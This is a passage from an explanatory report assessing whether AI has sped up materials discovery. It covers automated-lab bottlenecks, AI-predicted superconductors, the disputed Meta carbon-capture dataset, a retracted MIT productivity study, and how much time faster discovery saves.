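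Those percentages represent one successful sample and four successful samples. If the true success rate had never changed, at least four of the five successes would fall in the last 75 samples about 18% of the time. Most of those 75 samples came after the Bayesian optimization program joined, so either a better method or a larger set of results could explain the improvement. The group had no comparison series without feedback. However, the agents were trying to cover a wide range of metals, which probably lowered the success rate.

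### What limits an automated laboratory

Heating takes most of the time in the glovebox laboratory. Robots need about 76 minutes per sample to weigh, mix, grind and prepare it for diffraction, but an average heating cycle lasts 21 hours. Each of the two furnaces holds six samples if all six need the same temperature programme, so heating 352 samples takes at least 26 days. If every sample needed its own programme, heating would take 154 days.

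Heating samples together in one furnace also reduces feedback. A loop that runs 60 experiments one at a time takes about 52 days of heating, but it can update its model 59 times before the last experiment. Running 12 at a time cuts the heating to about four days but allows only four updates. The film loop avoided this problem because its films needed only ten minutes of heat. This may be one reason so many published loops deal with films, liquids and nanoparticles.

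Powders are also difficult for robots, because they stick, spill and clog. According to Fei and colleagues, self-driving laboratories for solid-state synthesis are rare mainly because they need reliable powder handling and high temperatures. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes a laboratory at the University of Nottingham that starts from liquids instead. Two robotic arms and a dispensing tool prepare a solution, put it in a furnace and take out the product. A program that learns from earlier results picked candidate materials with the pyrochlore structure, which might make good heat shields for engine parts. The researchers made some of them, but Attwood gives no measurements of how well they block heat.

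Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports for *Scientific American* that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container can also stop the A-Lab overnight. The laboratory then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

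Sisson writes that the A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This speedup can multiply with the acceleration factor, which measures how many fewer experiments a search needs. If robots run 100 times as many experiments a day and a loop needs a sixth as many, the search could in principle finish 600 times faster, provided that the software reads every sample correctly and the furnaces keep up.

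Measurement is often less automated than synthesis. In the glovebox laboratory, people seal each diffraction sample under plastic film and take it to an instrument outside. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated everything, but kept some manual steps because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

A loop also cannot correct a mistake that its instruments do not detect. For example, faster robots would not have fixed the A-Lab's misread diffraction patterns. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about automated laboratories in general, and adds that measuring a property in one sample does not prove that the explanation for it holds elsewhere.

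An automated laboratory can use only the methods its builders installed. Most automated laboratories for solid-state synthesis work in ordinary air, which rules out many halides and sulfides, so the glovebox is an advance. But two of the three agents in that laboratory could change only the composition, and none could choose to grow crystals from a molten salt or melt the ingredients with an arc. A laboratory with the same limits could not have used the molten-salt method that produced LaNiO₃ in the Johns Hopkins recipe trial. Sheng and colleagues also leave open whether a language model can help design an entirely new procedure.

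### What AI companies have shown

Periodic Labs has the most ambitious plans for feedback, but its main public result so far is Periodic Neon, the model that reads diffraction patterns. This result does not show a loop in which a model proposes a material, learns from failed attempts to make it, and then succeeds.

Google has published an example closer to a full loop. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected Google's Co-Scientist, a team of language-model agents, to a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from hot gases. They wanted a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of materials only a few atoms thick. Chemists normally make it by etching a solid with hazardous chemicals. The new recipe produced a layered material that resembles the target.

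TechFeed (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback and that the atomic structure is still unconfirmed. Of the study's three projects, the materials project relied most on people, who led the work, while the computer science project was fully autonomous. TechFeed also reports that, in a separate experiment, the system made three kinds of semiconductor film on the first attempt.

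*Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay about AI in science, says that base models have learned what is in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that scientists build up through years of practice and failure. In the MXene project, human researchers still supplied much of that craft.

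## Has AI brought useful materials sooner?

A new compound becomes a useful material when it does a job better than existing materials, or equally well for less money. AI has contributed to several improvements measured in the laboratory, but the best documented ones have not yet become products. In Latitude Media's *Can AI revolutionize materials discovery?*, Cubuk, then at Google DeepMind, said AI had not yielded any commercially deployable materials.

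To show that a material is useful, researchers have to compare its measured properties with those of the best material now used for the same purpose, because an ordinary material can look good next to a poor one.

### Superconductors from ElementsClaw

Chang (2026) reports in *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* that Alibaba's research institute, Damo Academy, announced ElementsClaw in July 2026. Damo Academy calls it the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors. Language models in the system search papers and choose the next step. Elements, a neural network trained on 125 million atomic structures, predicts stability and critical temperature. ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and selected 68,000 as likely superconductors. SuperCon, a widely used database, lists about 2,000 known superconductors.

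An earlier stage of the project gives some idea of how well such a selection works. According to *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Elements picked 1,524 crystals with predicted critical temperatures above 4 kelvin from about 72,000 in two databases. GPT-5 searched the literature on each, and people checked the answers. Earlier experiments had shown that 158 of the crystals superconduct and 385 do not, and the other 981 had no clear record. Superconductors therefore made up 29% of the crystals with a known result, and 72% of those with a predicted critical temperature above 15 kelvin. The search also found 66 superconductors that were missing from a standard database of superconductor structures.

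The 68,000 candidates also had to pass a classifier trained on those 543 known results, so their success rate could be higher than 29%. But it could be much lower, because chemists usually test a compound for superconductivity when they have some reason to expect it. Most of the 2.4 million crystals must also be hypothetical, since they far outnumber the ICSD's entries, and many may never form.

The team then made eight compounds. It expected seven to superconduct and included the eighth, HfZrRe, as a control because the system had predicted it would be unstable.

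| Compound | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Search of the 2.4 million crystals for relatives of earlier successes | Superconducts below 6.5 kelvin |
| HfZrRe₄ | Generated by the system | Superconducts below 5.9 kelvin |
| HfZr₃Re₈ | Generated by the system | Superconducts below 5.9 kelvin |
| Hf₃ZrRe₈ | Generated by the system | Superconducts below 5.7 kelvin |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME's list, which gives a different structure | Superconducts below 3.5 kelvin |
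| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Known crystal, not listed as a superconductor | Superconducts below about 2.5 kelvin |
| Zr₂VRe₃ | Chosen for its high predicted critical temperature | Formed, but not a bulk superconductor |
| HfZrRe | Control | Separated into several phases |

Six of the seven materials expected to superconduct did so. The announcement counts four, leaving out two close relatives of HfZrRe₄. The system also corrected GNoME's structure for Zr₄VRe₇, and X-ray diffraction results matched the corrected structure.

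These successes are closely related, however. Chemists already knew that ZrRe₂ and HfRe₂ superconduct, and HfZrRe₄ has the composition of an equal mixture of the two. Zr₃ScRe₈ is ZrRe₂ with a quarter of the zirconium replaced by scandium, and Zr₄VRe₇ is ZrRe₂ with an eighth of the rhenium replaced by vanadium. Whether such compounds count as new depends on the rules in the earlier dispute over mixtures. Six successes out of seven in one group of rhenium compounds provide little evidence about the other 68,000 candidates.

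None of the six is likely to replace a superconductor now in use. Niobium–titanium, the alloy in most hospital MRI magnets, superconducts below about 9 kelvin, and YBCO below about 92. Two of the new compounds would not superconduct even at 4.2 kelvin, the normal boiling point of liquid helium. About 82% of the weight of Zr₃ScRe₈, the best of them, is rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust.

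The measurements also show that the predictions can be far off. Elements predicted a critical temperature above 9 kelvin for Zr₃ScRe₈, at least 2.5 kelvin too high. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports that the network's average error is under 1 kelvin, but that is measured against calculated temperatures, not experimental ones. In Zr₂VRe₃, the magnetic signal corresponded to only about 0.3% of the sample. The team attributes this to the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which its DFT training data do not capture.

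The team also accepts that DFT describes cuprates and iron-based superconductors poorly. The cuprates, which include YBCO, have the highest critical temperatures of any superconductors at ordinary pressure.

Damo has made its predictions for all 2.4 million crystals free to use. 赵 reports that Yu Rong, who leads the institute's work on AI for science, said in July that many candidates remained to be explored. At the A-Lab's pace of about 21 recipes a day, trying each of the 68,000 candidates once would take about nine years. Physicists have also used machine learning to find two other superconductors, according to Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026).

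### Polymers, capacitors and batteries

The largest measured gain comes from plastics. In Latent Space's *Why There Is No AlphaFold for Materials* (2026), MIT chemical engineer Heather Kulik discusses how her group used AI to screen tens of thousands of materials and found a design for a polymer network that proved about four times as tough as conventional ones. The result surprised the experimenters, who would not have arrived at the design on their own.

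In Kulik's example, AI played a clear role and a real sample showed a large gain in toughness, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks. But the gain is relative to conventional designs, which may not include the toughest plastic on the market. A manufacturer also needs a plastic that is cheap, easy to mould and stiff enough for the job. The example could lead to more durable plastics, but there is no report of a manufacturer using it.

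Companies often use AI to adjust mixtures of known ingredients. Dunia Innovations, a Berlin company, uses models to propose formulations and robots to test them. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, describes a campaign of more than 2,500 tests on additives for supercapacitors, devices that store charge and release it quickly. The company reports that the best formulation raised the capacitance, the charge stored per volt, by 45%.

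The best result in a long series of tests tends to look better than it is, because the winner is often a formulation whose measurement happened to come out high. If all 2,500 tests were of different additives, none of them worked, and measurements scattered by 5%, the highest reading would still be about 17% above the average. Chance alone can't explain a gain of 45% unless the scatter was much larger, but repeated measurements would give a better estimate of the gain. Its value also depends on how good the starting formulation was.

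Searching for better mixtures of known ingredients avoids the main problem with predicted crystals, which is finding out whether they can be made. The University of Liverpool's mobile robot searched among mixtures when it ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a photocatalyst. Such projects may bring useful products sooner than the search for new compounds, though their gains depend on what the known ingredients can do.

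Battery materials are further from practical use. The lithium conductors that GPT-5 proposed in the Berkeley group's glovebox laboratory could count as successes with a conductivity of 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre, about 200 times lower than that of the liquid in an ordinary lithium-ion battery. Solid conductors can have other advantages, such as not catching fire as easily, but one that only just met the threshold would not conduct well enough for a battery that has to charge quickly.

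### Meta's candidates for capturing carbon dioxide

Some companies remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, where its concentration is only about 0.04%. They need a solid that binds carbon dioxide strongly enough to collect it at this concentration, takes it up in preference to water vapour, and releases it without too much heat. Metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) are promising because chemists can vary their pores in many ways.

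In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2024), from Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran about 38 million DFT calculations on carbon dioxide and water in more than 8,000 frameworks, mainly to train machine-learning models. They also searched the DFT results directly for frameworks that bind carbon dioxide with more than 0.5 eV and more strongly than water, and listed 135 candidates among 5,079 defect-free frameworks. An earlier screening with a simpler, hand-built model of the forces had found none.

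Berend Smit's group at the Swiss university EPFL tried to reproduce the result in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”* (Jin, Garcia and Smit, 2025). They found only one framework that met the criteria, and it was not among Meta's 135. They ran a smaller set of calculations, leaving out frameworks with 500 or more atoms in the unit cell and those with unpaired electrons. But the single energies they compared with Meta's agreed well, which ruled out the software as the cause. They blamed the structures and the way Meta's group had calculated the binding energies.

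About 40% of the structures came from database entries that Smit's group flagged as electrically charged. A real crystal is neutral, so such an entry must contain an error, such as missing hydrogen atoms or a charged solvent molecule deleted while cleaning up the file. DFT can still find a neutral, low-energy arrangement of the remaining atoms, but that is not the material chemists made. These structures gave unrealistically strong binding.

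The other problem is the reference energy. The binding energy comes from a subtraction:

E(binding) = E(framework with molecule) − E(empty framework) − E(molecule alone)

The relaxed empty framework may not be in its lowest-energy arrangement. Suppose it stops at an energy we call zero, but rotating some of its parts slightly would lower the energy to −0.40 eV. A carbon dioxide molecule disturbs the framework, which then shifts into the lower-energy arrangement, and the molecule itself binds by only 0.25 eV.

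| Reference for the empty framework | Calculated binding energy | Passes the 0.5 eV test? |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement, 0 | −0.40 − 0.25 = −0.65 eV | Yes |
| Better arrangement, −0.40 eV | −0.65 + 0.40 = −0.25 eV | No |

Most of the apparent binding is energy that the framework could have released without any carbon dioxide. Smit's group corrected for this by removing the molecule, relaxing the empty framework again, and using the lowest energy found. With this method, the carbon dioxide binding energies for a comparison set of frameworks ranged from −50 to −10 kilojoules per mole, which is also the usual range of measured heats of adsorption. Meta's values for the same set ranged from −100 to +75. (For comparison, 0.5 eV is about 48 kilojoules per mole.)

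Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's group had warned about both problems, and that their own method does not guarantee the lowest energy either. In the example, suppose the water calculation left the framework in its original arrangement and found that water binds by 0.45 eV. Measured against the new reference, water would seem to bind by only 0.05 eV. A fair comparison of the two molecules would require repeating the water calculation in the better arrangement.

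Meta's group doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but its members have since adopted the correction. Brabson, Medford and Sholl (2025), in *Comparing classical and machine learning force fields for modeling deformation*, call the extra relaxation necessary to avoid overestimating binding, and say that the 2023 project did it for only some materials because the dataset was so large. Two months later, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025), in *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, released new energies and told users to use them instead of the old ones. The new median binding energy is more than 0.1 eV weaker. The group also found that about 7% of the old calculations it checked were off by more than 0.2 eV because of a coarse numerical setting. It still reports many cases of binding stronger than 0.5 eV.

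The group kept the flagged structures, arguing that the test for charge relies on approximate rules of uncertain validity and that its own calculations use neutral cells. This doesn't fully answer Smit's objection, since a calculation can give a sensible energy for a framework that nobody has made. Users can choose a filtered version of the dataset, which seems safer for anyone looking for a material to test.

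Machine learning has not yet solved the problem either. Brabson and colleagues compared six learned potentials with DFT on 60 combinations of framework and molecule. None of the six, including one trained on the 2023 dataset, had an average error below 0.1 eV, the limit the researchers consider practical.

A metal-organic framework (MOF) that performs well in calculations still has to work in humid air for thousands of cycles. In *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (詹, 2026), the Hannover chemist Jürgen Caro points out that chemists already have more than 100,000 MOF structures and need ways to make those regenerate reliably despite moisture and impurities. Kulik's group is using AI to search for frameworks that meet seven goals at once, including low cost, selectivity and stability. Meta is working with Numat, a company that develops MOFs, whose experiments could test the predictions.

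### The productivity study that MIT disowned

For six months, the best evidence that AI speeds up industrial materials research seemed to be a paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, one group of teams at a time, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company developed 17% more new products.

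In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the results, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Because MIT doubts the data themselves, none of the paper's figures is usable, including the widely quoted 44%.

The study's design was good, because when a company introduces a tool to its teams in random order, the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. No trustworthy study appears to have replaced this one, so there is no reliable estimate of how much AI raises the output of a company's materials laboratory.

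The remaining evidence comes from single laboratories. Closed loops can reduce the number of experiments needed, but few studies compare them with human choice, and Montoya's group noticed no speed-up from AI. The most convincing evidence is the Haverford trial, in which software did modestly better than experienced chemists. Both faced the same kind of task, and the group tested their choices in the laboratory. But growing a crystal is an early step, and the study did not follow any crystal to a product. To measure whether AI helps companies sell useful materials sooner, researchers would need records of every project, including abandoned ones, with the dates of any first sample, first useful measurement and first sale.

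### Why a faster search saves little time

A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to practical use, Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society told 詹. Chemists have to make the material reliably in large amounts, and engineers have to shape it, join it to other parts and find out how it wears over many years. Aircraft and medical materials also need approval from regulators, and customers may have to redesign their products. Kulik says that machine learning has hardly begun to address how materials behave during manufacturing and in finished devices.

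Suppose a material takes 15 years to reach the market, two of them for discovery. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that stage takes 0.2 years, and the total falls from 15 years to 13.2. This saves 1.8 years, or 12%. In general, the new total is

T − D + D/s,

where T is the original total, D is the time spent on discovery and s is how many times faster discovery becomes. Even with instant discovery, the total can't fall below T − D, which is 13 years here.

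| Change | Total (years) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | |
| Discovery ten times faster | 13.2 | 12% |
| Instant discovery | 13 | 13% |
| Later stages 25% shorter, discovery unchanged | 11.75 | 22% |
| Discovery ten times faster, later stages 25% shorter | 9.95 | 34% |

A modest improvement in the later stages would save more time than making discovery instant. In 2011 the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative, which aimed to cut the time from discovery to use by at least half, and China later set a similar goal. Zhang says neither the time nor the cost has generally halved anywhere. Even if discovery were ten times faster, the later stages would have to take 44% less time to halve the total in the 15-year example.

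The example assumes that the material picked at the start succeeds, but many candidates fail during development. Suppose a company tries candidates one after another, spends three years on each failure, and picks a winner one time in four. On average, it will lose nine years to three failures before it finds the winner. If AI raised the odds to one in two, the company would average one failure and save six years. A company that tests several candidates at once would save more money than time. Better choices could matter much more than faster ones, but there is no good evidence yet that AI improves the odds at this stage.

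### Two verdicts from late 2026

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, told a scientific forum that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but that there had been no major breakthrough, 詹 reported on December 4, 2026. He added that many researchers were still exploring new kinds of AI models.

A Northwestern University professor whom 詹 also quotes is more positive. The professor said that developing an alloy might once have taken 20 years and might now take six months to three years. The professor credits teams that combine AI specialists with physicists, chemists and process engineers, and expects AI to help engineers balance strength, corrosion resistance, cost and ease of manufacture.

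Both could be right, because Novoselov is talking about breakthroughs and the professor is talking about the time it takes to develop an alloy. Alloys also suit AI better than most predicted compounds do. Their atoms often share sites at random, so the disorder that spoils so many predicted crystals is normal in an alloy. Metallurgists can also melt and test many similar compositions, which produces the kind of data that models learn from most easily.

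However, the professor names no alloy and doesn't make clear where the development time ends. If the 20 years included certification and the six months ended with a promising sample, the two figures would measure different things. Dates for the first sample, the certificate and the first sale of a few named alloys would be much better evidence.

It is also too early to judge AI by the number of products. GNoME's list came out in November 2023, so even a successful material from it would normally reach the market between 2033 and 2043. But a laboratory can measure a critical temperature or a conductivity soon after making a sample. If AI had already led to a far better superconductor or battery material, someone could have measured it by now. The documented superconductors and battery materials are not far better than existing ones, which supports Novoselov's verdict so far. The tougher polymer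 is a more substantial gain, though it is not yet a product.

Investment doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows only what people expect. Investors backed Periodic Labs before it had published any new material. The US Department of Energy is funding AI projects in materials and other fields through the Genesis Mission, a national programme. In October 2026 the department chose SLAC, a California laboratory, to lead a project that will connect AI directly to experiments on catalysts (SLAC, 2026). Projects like this may produce useful materials, but the awards are too recent to be evidence that AI has done so.
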